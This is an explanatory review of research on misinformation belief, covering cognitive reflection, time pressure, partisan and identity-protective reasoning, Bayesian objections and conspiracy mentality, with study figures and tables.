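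Participants with no time limit judged 72.7% of the headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for those in a hurry. For unfamiliar headlines, time pressure lowered d′, a measure of how well people tell true from false, from 1.44 to 1.17, with a 95% credible interval for the drop of 0.18 to 0.34. The acceptance threshold, c, was 0.39 without time pressure and 0.34 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so hurried people were not detectably more inclined to believe headlines in general.

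Haste therefore led to different errors in the two experiments. Sultan's participants made more mistakes on both true and false headlines, while Bago's mainly believed more false ones. The memory task or the choice of headlines may explain the difference. A third experiment had results closer to Bago's. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news items to the phones of 110 students in Germany three times a day for two weeks. The items came from the BBC or the German broadcaster Tagesschau, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had rewritten about a third of them to include something false.

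For a random half of the items, the text disappeared after seven seconds, although students could then take as long as they liked to judge it. They rated false items 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale when the text disappeared, and their ratings of true items did not clearly change. Part of the difference may come from memory, because the other items stayed on the screen next to the questions and students could reread them while answering.

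Time limits also reduce how much people read, so some of the effect attributed to a lack of deliberation in these experiments is probably due to unfinished reading. In a pilot for the six-second experiment, people without a limit took a median of 6.9 seconds to answer, so slower readers in the main experiment may have had to guess about a headline they had not finished. Bago and colleagues set their limit at the average time people took to read a headline, so their slower readers may have had to guess too.

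People who score high on the CRT seem to judge headlines better at first impression as well as after deliberation, because their advantage persisted in these experiments when they had little time. Bago and colleagues found that CRT scores were linked to discernment in the fast answers, though less strongly than in the considered ones. In the six-second experiment, the link was about as strong under time pressure as without it, although the interval is wide enough that the link could have shrunk by more than half.

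### What else does the CRT measure?

Ability might explain why people with higher CRT scores judge headlines more accurately. People who are comfortable with numbers find the bat-and-ball problem easier, and intelligent people may do better on both puzzles and headlines. Pennycook and Rand reply that CRT scores predict many other things, such as religious belief, even when researchers hold numeracy and general cognitive ability constant. But they did not measure either in their headline experiments, and they accept that the question is open.

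The six-second experiment weakens the case for numeracy as the explanation, because its four puzzles involved little or no arithmetic and scores on them still predicted d′. It does little to rule out general intelligence. In Bago's experiment, people with high CRT scores were also slightly better at remembering the dots (r = .11), a task that doesn't involve resisting a tempting answer.

Knowledge is harder to rule out, and it would explain why high scorers do well even in a hurry. One of the false headlines in Pennycook and Rand's first sample claimed that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted the legal authority to remove President Trump. A reader who knows that courts cannot remove a president will reject this at once, while one who doesn't could reflect for some time without working out that it is false.

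Pennycook and Rand checked a simple version of this explanation by dropping the headlines that participants said they had seen before. The correlation between the CRT and discernment fell only from .27 to .24, so high scorers did not do better just because they had already seen the stories. But the check provides little evidence about the role of general knowledge of politics or science, which the survey did not measure.

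Dual-process theorists themselves give knowledge a role. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* (Maglić, Pavlović and Franc, 2021) summarises the psychologist Keith Stanovich's account, in which correcting an intuition requires mental capacity, willingness to make the effort, and relevant knowledge. On climate change, where earlier research had found that better reasoners were more polarised, Pennycook and Rand suggest that laypeople know too little climate science for careful thought to lead them to the right answer. Reflecting on a headline consists largely of comparing it with what one already knows, so reflection and knowledge are not strict alternatives.

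The remaining explanation is that the correlation between CRT scores and discernment reflects how carefully people take the survey. Someone who rushes through to collect the payment will get the puzzles wrong and will also rate headlines carelessly, so their ratings of true and false headlines will differ less. That alone would produce the correlation. It could also produce the plausibility result, because careless ratings tend to bunch together, while careful ones are lower for implausible headlines and higher for plausible ones.

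Arechar and colleagues' data show that this is a serious possibility. They included attention checks throughout the survey, and people who passed more of them had better discernment in every country. The link was, if anything, slightly stronger than the one for the CRT (4.0 points per standard deviation, compared with 3.4). They analysed each trait separately, so the results do not show whether CRT scores would still predict discernment among equally attentive people.

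To rule out random answers, Pennycook and Rand rescored the CRT by counting only the tempting wrong answers, such as 10 cents, which someone typing at random would seldom give. The results were similar. But this doesn't rule out hurried answers, because a participant in a hurry would also give the tempting answers, which come to mind first.

Other evidence suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation. The six-second experiment paid for correct answers and excluded people who failed two or more of its six attention checks, and high CRT scorers still did better. But their d′ was only 0.30 higher than that of low scorers, less than half the difference of 0.66 in the 31 pooled experiments. The difference could be smaller because carelessness inflates the link in other experiments, or because the puzzles and headlines were different. Maglić and colleagues also cite research in which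 more analytic people used social media more discerningly, and that behavior does not depend on how carefully people answer a questionnaire.

A final worry is that many regular survey-takers have already seen the bat-and-ball problem. Pennycook and Rand cite an analysis of more than 2,500 participants in which repeated exposure to the CRT did not significantly weaken its ability to predict any of 17 other measures.

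### Actively open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and give it fair weight, which someone can lack even if they are good at puzzles. It includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being open to new information. Researchers measure it with questionnaires of 6 to 41 statements, in which people report how they usually think, whereas the CRT tests how well they perform. Scores on the two correlate at only about .2 to .3, so they measure largely different things.

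There are good reasons to expect open-mindedness to predict belief at least as well as CRT scores do. People often have a stake in whether a headline is true, but they have none in the answer to a CRT puzzle. Solving the puzzle shows that a person can override a first impression, but it doesn't show that they are willing to do so when they like the impression. A three-puzzle CRT also allows only four possible scores, and that imprecision weakens any correlation.

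In the 16-country data, two self-reported measures that somewhat resemble open-mindedness predicted discernment about as well as the CRT did. Discernment was 3.7 points higher for each standard deviation of stated preference for analytic thinking. It was 3.4 points higher for each standard deviation of agreement that political opinions should rest on evidence and arguments rather than on what one's party says. Shevchenko and colleagues found that students who were more dogmatic, which is close to the opposite of open-minded, gave false items higher ratings. They also gave the students CRT puzzles but reported no comparable result for those scores. With only 110 students, they could easily have missed a modest link.

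Maglić and colleagues compared open-mindedness with CRT scores in 12,490 people from 17 countries, surveyed before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. More open-minded people were more likely to keep their distance from others, follow hygiene advice and support restrictions. People with higher CRT scores were no more likely to do any of these, and they adhered slightly less to strict hygiene. Open-mindedness was clearly the better predictor of behaviour and policy support, but these don't show whether people believe false claims. People can wash their hands because they are worried or because others do.

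The gap between CRT scores and open-mindedness is smaller for beliefs. In one earlier pandemic study that Maglić and colleagues review, higher CRT scores and greater open-mindedness were both associated with fewer unfounded beliefs about the virus. Self-reports also have a weakness, because some people who think they are open-minded are not.

Open-mindedness does not seem to make people more even-handed about politics either. Hubeny and colleagues found that neither higher CRT scores nor greater open-mindedness was associated with significantly lower myside bias. This is strange because some psychologists define actively open-minded thinking as a set of dispositions to avoid that bias. One proposed explanation is that open-minded people are fairer only about beliefs they hold weakly. The result matters because, according to Alabri, myside bias predicts susceptibility to health misinformation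 more strongly than numeracy or CRT scores do.

### How large is the protection?

In Pennycook and Rand's overall correlations of .27 and .22, CRT scores account for 7% and 5% of the variation in discernment. Of every 100 people in the upper half on the CRT, about 59 (for .27) or 57 (for .22) would also be in the upper half on discernment. Measurement error probably makes the link look a little weaker than it is, but careless answering would make it look stronger if it affects both scores.

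Over 20 headlines, a high CRT scorer would judge one or two more correctly than a low scorer. The gap was 11 percentage points in the pooled experiments and, by the same calculation, about 5 points (79% against 74%) among participants with no time limit in the six-second experiment. Most people differ by less than these high and low scorers do.

The benefit of having time to think is smaller, but the evidence for it is stronger because the researchers chose at random who had to hurry. In the six-second experiment, the benefit was 3 percentage points, or one more headline judged correctly out of 32. In the phone experiment, the gap between students' ratings of true and false items was about a quarter smaller when the text disappeared. These experiments gave people a few extra seconds with a headline but didn't make them more reflective in general, so they can't show how much someone would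 gain from becoming as reflective as people who score well on the CRT.

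## Do people believe false claims because those claims suit their side?

Experiments pooled by Sultan and colleagues show that Americans more readily believe headlines that suit their party. Psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want rather than towards accuracy. The other is that partisans have learned different things and trust different sources, so the same headline seems more plausible to one side than to the other.

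The answer affects what might reduce belief in false claims. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022), Pennycook and Rand recommend spreading accurate information and teaching people to think more critically. But if Dan Kahan is right, better reasoning alone will not end political conflict over facts, because people will use it to defend their side.

### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for a political form of motivated reasoning. His 2017 working paper *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* defines it as the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence in line with the beliefs of one's group. Kahan also argues there that people accept misinformation more readily, and resist correction more, when the misinformation affirms their identity.

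In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain the tendency by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does that citizen no harm. But if their friends and colleagues treat the opinion as a sign of loyalty, they could lose trust, standing or even work by holding the wrong one. It is therefore rational for each person to believe what their group believes, although this is bad for a democracy that has to agree on the facts.

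Kahan and colleagues expect this only on the few factual questions where answers signal which group a person belongs to. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, and on such questions good reasoners use their skill to get closer to the truth. On gun control or climate change, anyone can learn what their side thinks, but finding the flaw in an unwelcome study takes skill. They therefore predict that the most able reasoners will be the most polarised on these issues. If political disagreement came from poor understanding of science, the most able reasoners should be the closest to agreement.

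### The skin cream and the gun ban

To test this, they measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and disposition to reason with numbers, and then gave them one problem to solve. In one version of the problem, researchers had tried out a new cream for skin rashes. Participants saw a table of results and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The table below has the same layout, with simpler numbers.

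| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use the cream | 80 | 20 |

The cream seems to do harm, because only 67% of the people who used it got better, compared with 80% of those who did not use it. Most people conclude that it works because they take a shortcut. They compare the 200 users who got better with either the 100 users who did not or the 80 non-users who did. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. For some participants, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed that the cream helped.

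Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. In one version, the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, but the shortcut led to the conclusion that it increased crime. A liberal Democrat would dislike that conclusion and have a reason to look harder. In the other version, the ban increased crime but the shortcut made it seem to reduce crime, which a liberal Democrat would welcome and have no reason to check. The reverse applied to a conservative Republican.

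Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin cream version but only 57% solved the gun version. The next table shows how much more likely highly numerate people (seven correct answers on the numeracy test) were to solve the gun problem than less numerate people (three correct answers) with the same politics. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

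| | Correct answer suits own side | Correct answer suits other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer suited their side. As a result, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side than when it suited the other side. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. In the skin cream versions, political outlook made no meaningful difference.

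The claim that numeracy increases polarisation depends on the difference between those two gaps. That difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 36. The evidence that people of all abilities favoured their own side is much stronger.

### How have replications fared?

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, had already found a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Participants took the test and then judged whether it was a valid measure of open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. Participants on each side rated the test as more valid when they had read that their own side scored higher, and this difference was largest among the highest scorers.

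Several other research groups have reported that more sophisticated people judge new information in a more partisan way. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) cites five further papers with this result and one exception.

Attempts to replicate the table problem's results have been mixed. Ballarini and Sloman used the problem to test a way of reducing bias and reported that they had failed to replicate the effect. Kahan's research group disputed how much this showed, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) examines whether their experiment was a convincing replication. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) applied the problem to immigration policy, testing 746 people in Western Europe. It again found that people made less use of their numerical skill when the data went against their views. But highly numerate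 participants were no more polarised than the rest, contrary to the distinctive prediction of Kahan's theory that they would be.

### Could unbiased people produce the same pattern?

People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without any bias, simply because they start from different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how:

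odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Kahan accepts this point and gives an example in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016). Daphne, a Democrat, puts the odds that humans are causing climate change at 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. Rita, a Republican, puts them at 0.01 to 1, or 1%. Both read a study and agree that it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that the evidence would be three times as probable if humans were causing climate change as if they were not. Daphne's odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and Rita's to 0.03 to 1, or 3%. The gap between them has grown from 32 points to 57, and a pollster would now count Daphne as a believer and Rita as a sceptic, though they treated the study in the same way.

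Trust in sources can widen the gap further. If Rita thinks the journal would have published such a study whether or not it was true, her likelihood ratio is 1 and she doesn't change her mind. Bayes' rule allows this because it doesn't specify where the likelihood ratio should come from. Whether Rita is biased depends on why she distrusts the journal. She may have seen it make mistakes, or she may just dislike its conclusions.

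Tappin and colleagues apply this objection to experiments like the one on gun control. Swapping the column headings changes both whether the result suits a person's side and whether it fits what that person already believed about guns. A sensible person checks a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, and numerate people are better at finding the mistake when they check. They could therefore produce Kahan's pattern without caring what their side thinks. The same three researchers make the general case against such designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*.

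One result in the original experiment fits this objection. Someone with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to solve the gun problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many participants of all political views expected the ban to fail. If so, expectations strongly affected people's answers even where party loyalty could not explain the effect.

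### Tests that take prior beliefs into account

*Bayesian or biased?* avoids the problem by measuring what people believe before and after they receive new information. In the first of its two experiments, about 500 Americans rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements favoured Democrats and half Republicans. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they rated all the statements again. Tappin and colleagues could then compare each new rating with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%.

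People with higher CRT scores ended up closer to the prescribed answers, although the link was weak (a rank correlation of −.20 between CRT scores and average error in percentage points). They also responded more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than low scorers did. Low scorers had responded too little to welcome signals and too much to unwelcome ones. High scorers mostly lacked this reverse bias and did not clearly favour their own side, so the difference is not good evidence for Kahan's view.

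A second experiment, with about 1,000 people, had similar results. This time participants themselves estimated how reliable the signals were, and Tappin and colleagues used those estimates to calculate the prescribed answers. That makes the experiment a weaker test of Kahan's theory, which holds that people are biased in this very judgement of how much weight evidence deserves. If some participants rated the signals as less reliable after seeing an unwelcome one, their bias would have counted as correct reasoning.

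Both experiments may also have been too simple to provoke identity-protective reasoning. A single word gives a clever person little to argue against, and Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that none of their statements concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control.

On the other hand, Kahan usually measures how people rate the quality of evidence, which can be a misleading guide to what they end up believing. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women criticised the research more than other readers did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

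Tappin, Pennycook and Rand then returned to the type of experiment Kahan uses. In the three studies of *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), they measured people's prior beliefs about the issue and adjusted for them statistically. After this adjustment, political identity still affected how people reasoned about new information, but they found no evidence that this effect was larger among more sophisticated people. The influence of prior beliefs, however, increased fairly consistently with sophistication.

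This is the best evidence against Kahan's prediction about able reasoners. It also supports his broader claim that identity matters, but only partly, because surveys measure prior beliefs imperfectly. If a few questions miss some of what a Republican believes about guns, the statistical model will count the effect of those missed beliefs as an effect of being a Republican.

### Were people lazy, or biased, or both?

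Researchers also disagree about how to measure bias in headline experiments. Pennycook and Rand concluded in 2019 that people who fall for fake news are "lazy, not biased", because people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones whichever side the headlines favoured. Pennycook told PsyPost that the participants "did not act like intense partisans".

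The psychologist Bertram Gawronski replied in *Partisan bias in the identification of fake news* (2021) that discernment is the wrong measure of partisan bias, because someone can tell true from false equally well for both parties' headlines and still accept their own party's more readily.

Even if reflective people believe fewer of their own side's falsehoods, they may not be less biased towards that side. Suppose someone who scores low on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) accepts 60% of the false headlines that suit their party and 50% of those that suit the other, while a high scorer accepts 40% and 20%. The high scorer believes fewer falsehoods of both kinds but favours their own side by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the low scorer.

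In *A signal detection approach to understanding the identification of fake news*, Batailler, Brannon, Gawronski and colleagues (2022) reanalysed existing experiments, scoring truth sensitivity (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c) separately. They found partisan bias in the threshold, so people needed less convincing when a headline suited their side. Later and larger datasets support this. In Sultan and colleagues' pooled experiments, whether a headline suited a person's party also mainly affected the threshold, and more so for people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Kahan would predict that difference, but it also fits the idea that sophisticated people rely more on their prior beliefs. Hubeny and colleagues found that myside bias accounted for a considerable share of the differences in how much misinformation people believed, though no trait they measured reliably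 predicted who was more biased.

So people were biased as well as lazy, if "biased" only means that they accept their own side's claims more easily. But a lower threshold doesn't reveal a motive, because someone who follows Bayes' rule would also lower it for claims they expect to be true. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a reader who calls a headline true whenever it is more likely true than false has the threshold

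c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

where the prior odds are the odds the reader gives to headlines of that kind before considering how plausible this particular one is. The average scores in Hubeny and colleagues' political study imply thresholds of about 0.05 for congenial headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones. Put into the formula with the average d′ of 0.52, these correspond to a reader who expects 49% of congenial headlines and 41% of uncongenial ones to be true. That is a small difference in expectations, and ordinary experience with one's usual news sources could produce it. It has a large effect because participants were poor at telling true headlines from false ones, and the weaker the evidence, the more a sensible reader relies on expectations. No one measured these expectations, so the calculation shows only that the average bias doesn't require motivated reasoning.

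### Does political outlook predict belief better than analytic thinking?

Pennycook and Rand's critics also argue that CRT scores are a fairly weak predictor. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) compared four predictors of how well 2,622 Americans told true headlines from false ones on the 20-item Misinformation Susceptibility Test. The last column gives estimates of the correlations without random measurement error.

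| Predictor | Correlation with discernment | Corrected for measurement error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .43 | .54 |
| Conservatism | −.34 | −.37 |
| Numeracy | .25 | .42 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | .15 | .22 |

Open-mindedness accounts for 18% of the variation in discernment, conservatism for 12% and Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores for only 2%. Roozenbeek and colleagues conclude that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better than analytic thinking does. The ranking is less certain for numeracy, which overtakes conservatism after the correction. The study's numeracy test was short and so easy that many people answered every question correctly.

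The conclusion also depends on what they mean by myside bias. They used a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, with statements such as "people should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong", and treated low scores as a sign of the bias. They did not compare how people judged headlines that suited and opposed their side. Hubeny and colleagues, who measured the bias directly, found that open-minded people did not have significantly less of it. The questionnaire may therefore predict discernment for some other reason.

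The result for conservatism has a similar problem. If people believe what suits their side, liberals should do worse on falsehoods that flatter liberals, but this test has none. Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the analysis without the three most right-leaning false headlines and reached the same conclusions, which makes it less likely that a few slanted headlines produced the link. Conservatives could still do worse because they know or trust different sources. The study is therefore weak evidence that party loyalty misleads people, though it is good evidence that three CRT puzzles predict discernment poorly.

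### Which experiment would divide the two accounts?

Both camps can accept that reflective people are better at telling true claims from false ones, and that people of all abilities more readily accept claims that suit their side. Pennycook and Rand's own work with Tappin suggests that political identity has some influence beyond the prior beliefs people report. They still disagree with Kahan about how much of the partisan difference comes from a wish to agree with one's group, and whether good reasoners are more swayed by that wish.

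An experiment could separate the accounts by changing what evidence means for someone's side without changing the evidence or their prior beliefs. Kahan describes one that comes close. Participants judged evidence for global warming after reading about either geoengineering, which might limit warming without restricting business, or the need for stricter emission limits. People who favoured free markets, and so tended to doubt climate change, rated the evidence as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, while people suspicious of markets found it less convincing. If only prior beliefs about the climate mattered, the geoengineering article should have made no difference.

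A Bayesian can reply that the article also gave readers information. Someone who suspects that climate scientists exaggerate to justify regulation might reasonably trust them more after learning that some of them study other solutions. The experiment also measured how people rated the evidence, and the coffee study shows that ratings and beliefs can differ.

A better version would measure each person's beliefs and trust in the source before and after they see the evidence, and would test their numeracy or cognitive reflection. Kahan's theory predicts that beliefs will move with the political meaning of the evidence, especially among people who reason well. The Bayesian account predicts no movement beyond what changes in trust can explain. Since trust may itself be motivated, researchers could also pay a random half of the participants for accurate answers. Payment rewards accuracy without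 adding any information about the climate, so it should narrow the partisan gap if people are protecting their identity, but not if they are reporting what their experience has taught them. Even then, the gap could narrow because some participants had been repeating their side's claim without ever believing it.

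## Why are people who suspect conspiracies more likely to accept other false claims?

Conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to explain events by secret plots, is associated with belief in falsehoods from both political sides and in some unrelated to politics, whereas party loyalty makes people readier to believe claims that suit their own side. Conspiracy mentality is broader than belief in a particular conspiracy theory, such as the theory that British agents murdered Princess Diana. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can be generally suspicious and still reject a given theory, although people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others too.

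### The five-item questionnaire

*Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) introduced a short test of conspiracy belief that names no event or culprit. Respondents rate how likely each of five statements is to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain), and researchers average the ratings. The table paraphrases the statements and gives the average ratings of 1,640 volunteers who answered in English and 1,007 who answered in Turkish.

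| Statement | English | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public never hears about many very important events | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence political decisions | 6.5 | 8.2 |

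Scores are fairly stable. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* cites a correlation of .84 between two sittings, which were two weeks apart in Bruder's study. *On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* defends such statements on the grounds that they typically favour no ideology and are neither true nor false. This defence is more convincing for the last two statements than for the first, which is hard to deny. An ordinary cynic can therefore get a middle-range score without believing in any grand plot.

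### Is the link built into the test items?

Many false headlines allege a plot. If people who suspect conspiracies believe those headlines, the correlation between suspecting conspiracies and accepting false claims comes partly from measuring the same belief twice. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test has this problem. Researchers who try to separate conspiracy theories from other misinformation don't always succeed. In *On the relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs, misinformation, and vaccine hesitancy*, Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2022) used separate lists of COVID-19 conspiracy theories and vaccine misinformation, but the misinformation list included the claim that the vaccine is a money-making scam by drug companies.

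The cleanest solution would be to drop every item that alleges a plot. Two studies did something close to this by sorting false claims into types. In *Social Psychological Predictors of Belief in Fake News*, Szebeni, Lönnqvist and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2021) asked 295 Hungarians how true they thought 18 news items were. The items were pro-government, anti-government or non-political, with three true and three false items of each kind. One of the false non-political items recommended bicarbonate of soda to prevent cancer. In *Factors Predicting Willingness to Share COVID-19 Misinformation*, Lobato, Powell and colleagues (2020) asked 296 Americans how likely they would be to share 18 false or unverifiable claims about the pandemic. Both studies used the five-item questionnaire.

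| Claims | Outcome | Correlation with conspiracy mentality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, false pro-government news | Belief | .27 |
| Hungary, false anti-government news | Belief | .22 |
| Hungary, false non-political news | Belief | .29 |
| Hungary, true news of all three types | Belief | −.02 to .09 |
| US, COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Sharing | .49 |
| US, severity and spread of COVID-19 | Sharing | .45 |
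| US, treatment and prevention | Sharing | .43 |
| US, miscellaneous | Sharing | .40 |

In both studies, most of the link remained when the claims were not about conspiracies. The Hungarian study is better evidence because it measured belief and included true news for comparison. Suspicious Hungarians did not simply rate everything as true. But a correlation of .29 explains only 8% of the variance, the sample came from Facebook, and each score rests on three items that did not correlate well with each other. This imprecision probably makes the links with false news look weaker than they are, and it could also hide a small link with true news.

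The larger American correlations are harder to interpret. Lobato and colleagues included no true claims, and willingness to share one type of claim correlated strongly with willingness to share the others (.81 to .90). Suspicious participants may therefore have been more willing to share anything.

### Less analytic thinking

People who rely on intuition might both suspect conspiracies and believe false news. In *Reasons to Believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) cite two meta-analyses that link thinking style to conspiracy belief, with correlations of .19 in one and .15 to .21 in the other. More reflective people believe somewhat less in conspiracies. The link may be causal, since Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues (2025) report in *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* that reflection also reduces such belief. They say that weak manipulations limited the few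 earlier experiments.

Even so, reflection can't explain much of the link between conspiracy belief and belief in false news. If it were the only thing connecting them, their correlation should equal the product of reflection's correlations with each. In Pennycook and Rand's data, the strongest correlation between CRT scores and belief in false political headlines was −.25. Multiplying that by −.19, the correlation between reflection and conspiracy belief, gives about .05, far below the .22 to .29 found in Hungary. Correcting for noisy measurement would raise the figure somewhat, but not fivefold.

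The strongest believers don't see themselves as unreflective either. Karlsson and colleagues gave 430 Swedes a 15-item scale covering five kinds of conspiracy, from government wrongdoing to the cover-up of alien contact. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers, and found four groups. Except for age and CRT scores, the figures below are averages on scales from 1 to 5.

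| | Lowest belief | Fairly low | Fairly high | Strongest belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants | 38% | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| Average age | 35 | 28 | 27 | 39 |
| Self-rated analytic ability | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.99 |
| Self-rated use of analytic thinking | 3.74 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 3.75 |
| Self-rated intuitive ability | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.55 | 3.75 |
| Self-rated use of intuition | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.38 | 3.54 |
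| CRT puzzles solved, out of 4 | 2.61 | 2.43 | 2.35 | 2.39 |
| Acceptance of vaccine science | 4.41 | 3.85 | 3.27 | 2.09 |

The groups ranked in the same order for belief in all five kinds of conspiracy, which fits the idea of one general tendency to believe in conspiracies. The strongest believers rated themselves high on both intuition and analysis. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that people may form a suspicion by intuition and then defend it by analysis, but they call this speculative.

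A simpler possibility is that age alone produced the dip in the middle. The two middle groups, which rated themselves lowest on analysis, were also the youngest, because nearly half the sample were high-school students of 16 or 17, and teenagers may rate themselves lower on analysis than adults do. But Karlsson and colleagues cite an earlier study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a similar dip, so age may not fully explain it.

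The groups did not differ significantly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but the top group had only 37 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It does show that strong believers think of themselves as analytic, so advice to "think for yourself" is unlikely to be new to them.

### Distrust and the need for certainty

Most corrections of false claims come from officials, experts or established media. Someone who thinks these sources are part of a plot has little reason to believe their denial of a claim, and may even take it as a sign of guilt. Distrust of scientists in particular could work this way.

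Simple distrust of the authorities doesn't fit the Hungarian results, however. Viktor Orbán's government had great influence over public and private media at the time, and government-friendly outlets spread false stories. People who distrust those in power should have been warier of pro-government falsehoods, yet those with a high conspiracy mentality believed them more than others did. Conspiracy mentality was also almost unrelated to satisfaction with the government (r = .05). A distrust of all politicians might explain why suspicious people believe bad things about any of them, but not why they believe the claim about bicarbonate of soda.

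Suspicion and gullibility can also go together. In a survey of about 700 people, *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* found that conspiracy beliefs correlated with both general mistrust of what others say (.30) and credulity (.23). People who have rejected the usual sources still have to get information somewhere, and may have no good way to choose among the alternatives.

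Another explanation is that believing in plots comforts people by making frightening or confusing events seem less random. Biddlestone and colleagues pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants to test such ideas. Conspiracy belief correlated at .14 with epistemic motives, which include the desire for certainty and thinking styles, and at .16 with existential motives, which include anxiety and feeling little control. The links were weaker in experiments than in surveys. These needs may contribute to suspicion, but they account for only 2% to 3% of the differences between people.

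They also explain little of the link with false news. Szebeni and colleagues measured the need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty that makes people want quick, firm answers. It correlated with conspiracy mentality (.24) and with belief in non-political falsehoods (.26), but not with belief in anti-government ones (−.06). After they adjusted for need for closure, political and scientific knowledge, and satisfaction with the government, conspiracy mentality still predicted belief in the non-political falsehoods.

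### A low bar for alternative accounts

Suspicious people may also need less evidence to accept an account that differs from the official one. Bruder and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed well-known conspiracy theories were more likely to believe one about the success of the energy drink Red Bull. The researchers had made that theory up, so nobody could have heard evidence for it.

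Researchers also need to ask about conspiracies that really happened, to tell whether people accept claims on too little evidence or are poor at telling true claims from false ones. Examples include Watergate and tobacco companies' suppression of research that threatened their business. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* argues that most research defines conspiracy theories as irrational beliefs, so believers unsurprisingly seem to reason badly.

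Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, asked 663 people about 16 verified and 16 unverified conspiracies. People with a higher conspiracy mentality believed more of the unverified ones (r = .67), but also more of the verified ones (r = .49). Overall, they were readier to call the claims true (r = .64) and, to a lesser extent, worse at telling the two kinds apart (r = −.41). All these correlations are probably higher than in the general public, because the team deliberately recruited many people who believed at least one far-fetched claim.

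The study can also be used to compare the explanations. Conspiracy mentality was still associated with poorer judgement after adjustment for CRT scores, scientific reasoning, general knowledge, trust in experts, political outlook and five demographic factors, but the link was about half as strong as before adjustment (a standardised coefficient of −.22). Trust in experts was the strongest of the other predictors (.24), while CRT scores added almost nothing (.06).

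People who reject every conspiracy aren't good judges either. Robson and colleagues compared 258 people who believed verified and unverified claims rather indiscriminately, 205 who rejected both, and 200 who could tell them apart. On average, the believers solved 3.7 of 7 Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, the rejecters 3.8, and the good judges 4.8. General knowledge and scientific reasoning showed the same pattern. Tagand and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?* that people low in conspiracy mentality underestimated how common conspiracies are, but were still better than highly suspicious people at telling warranted claims from unwarranted ones.

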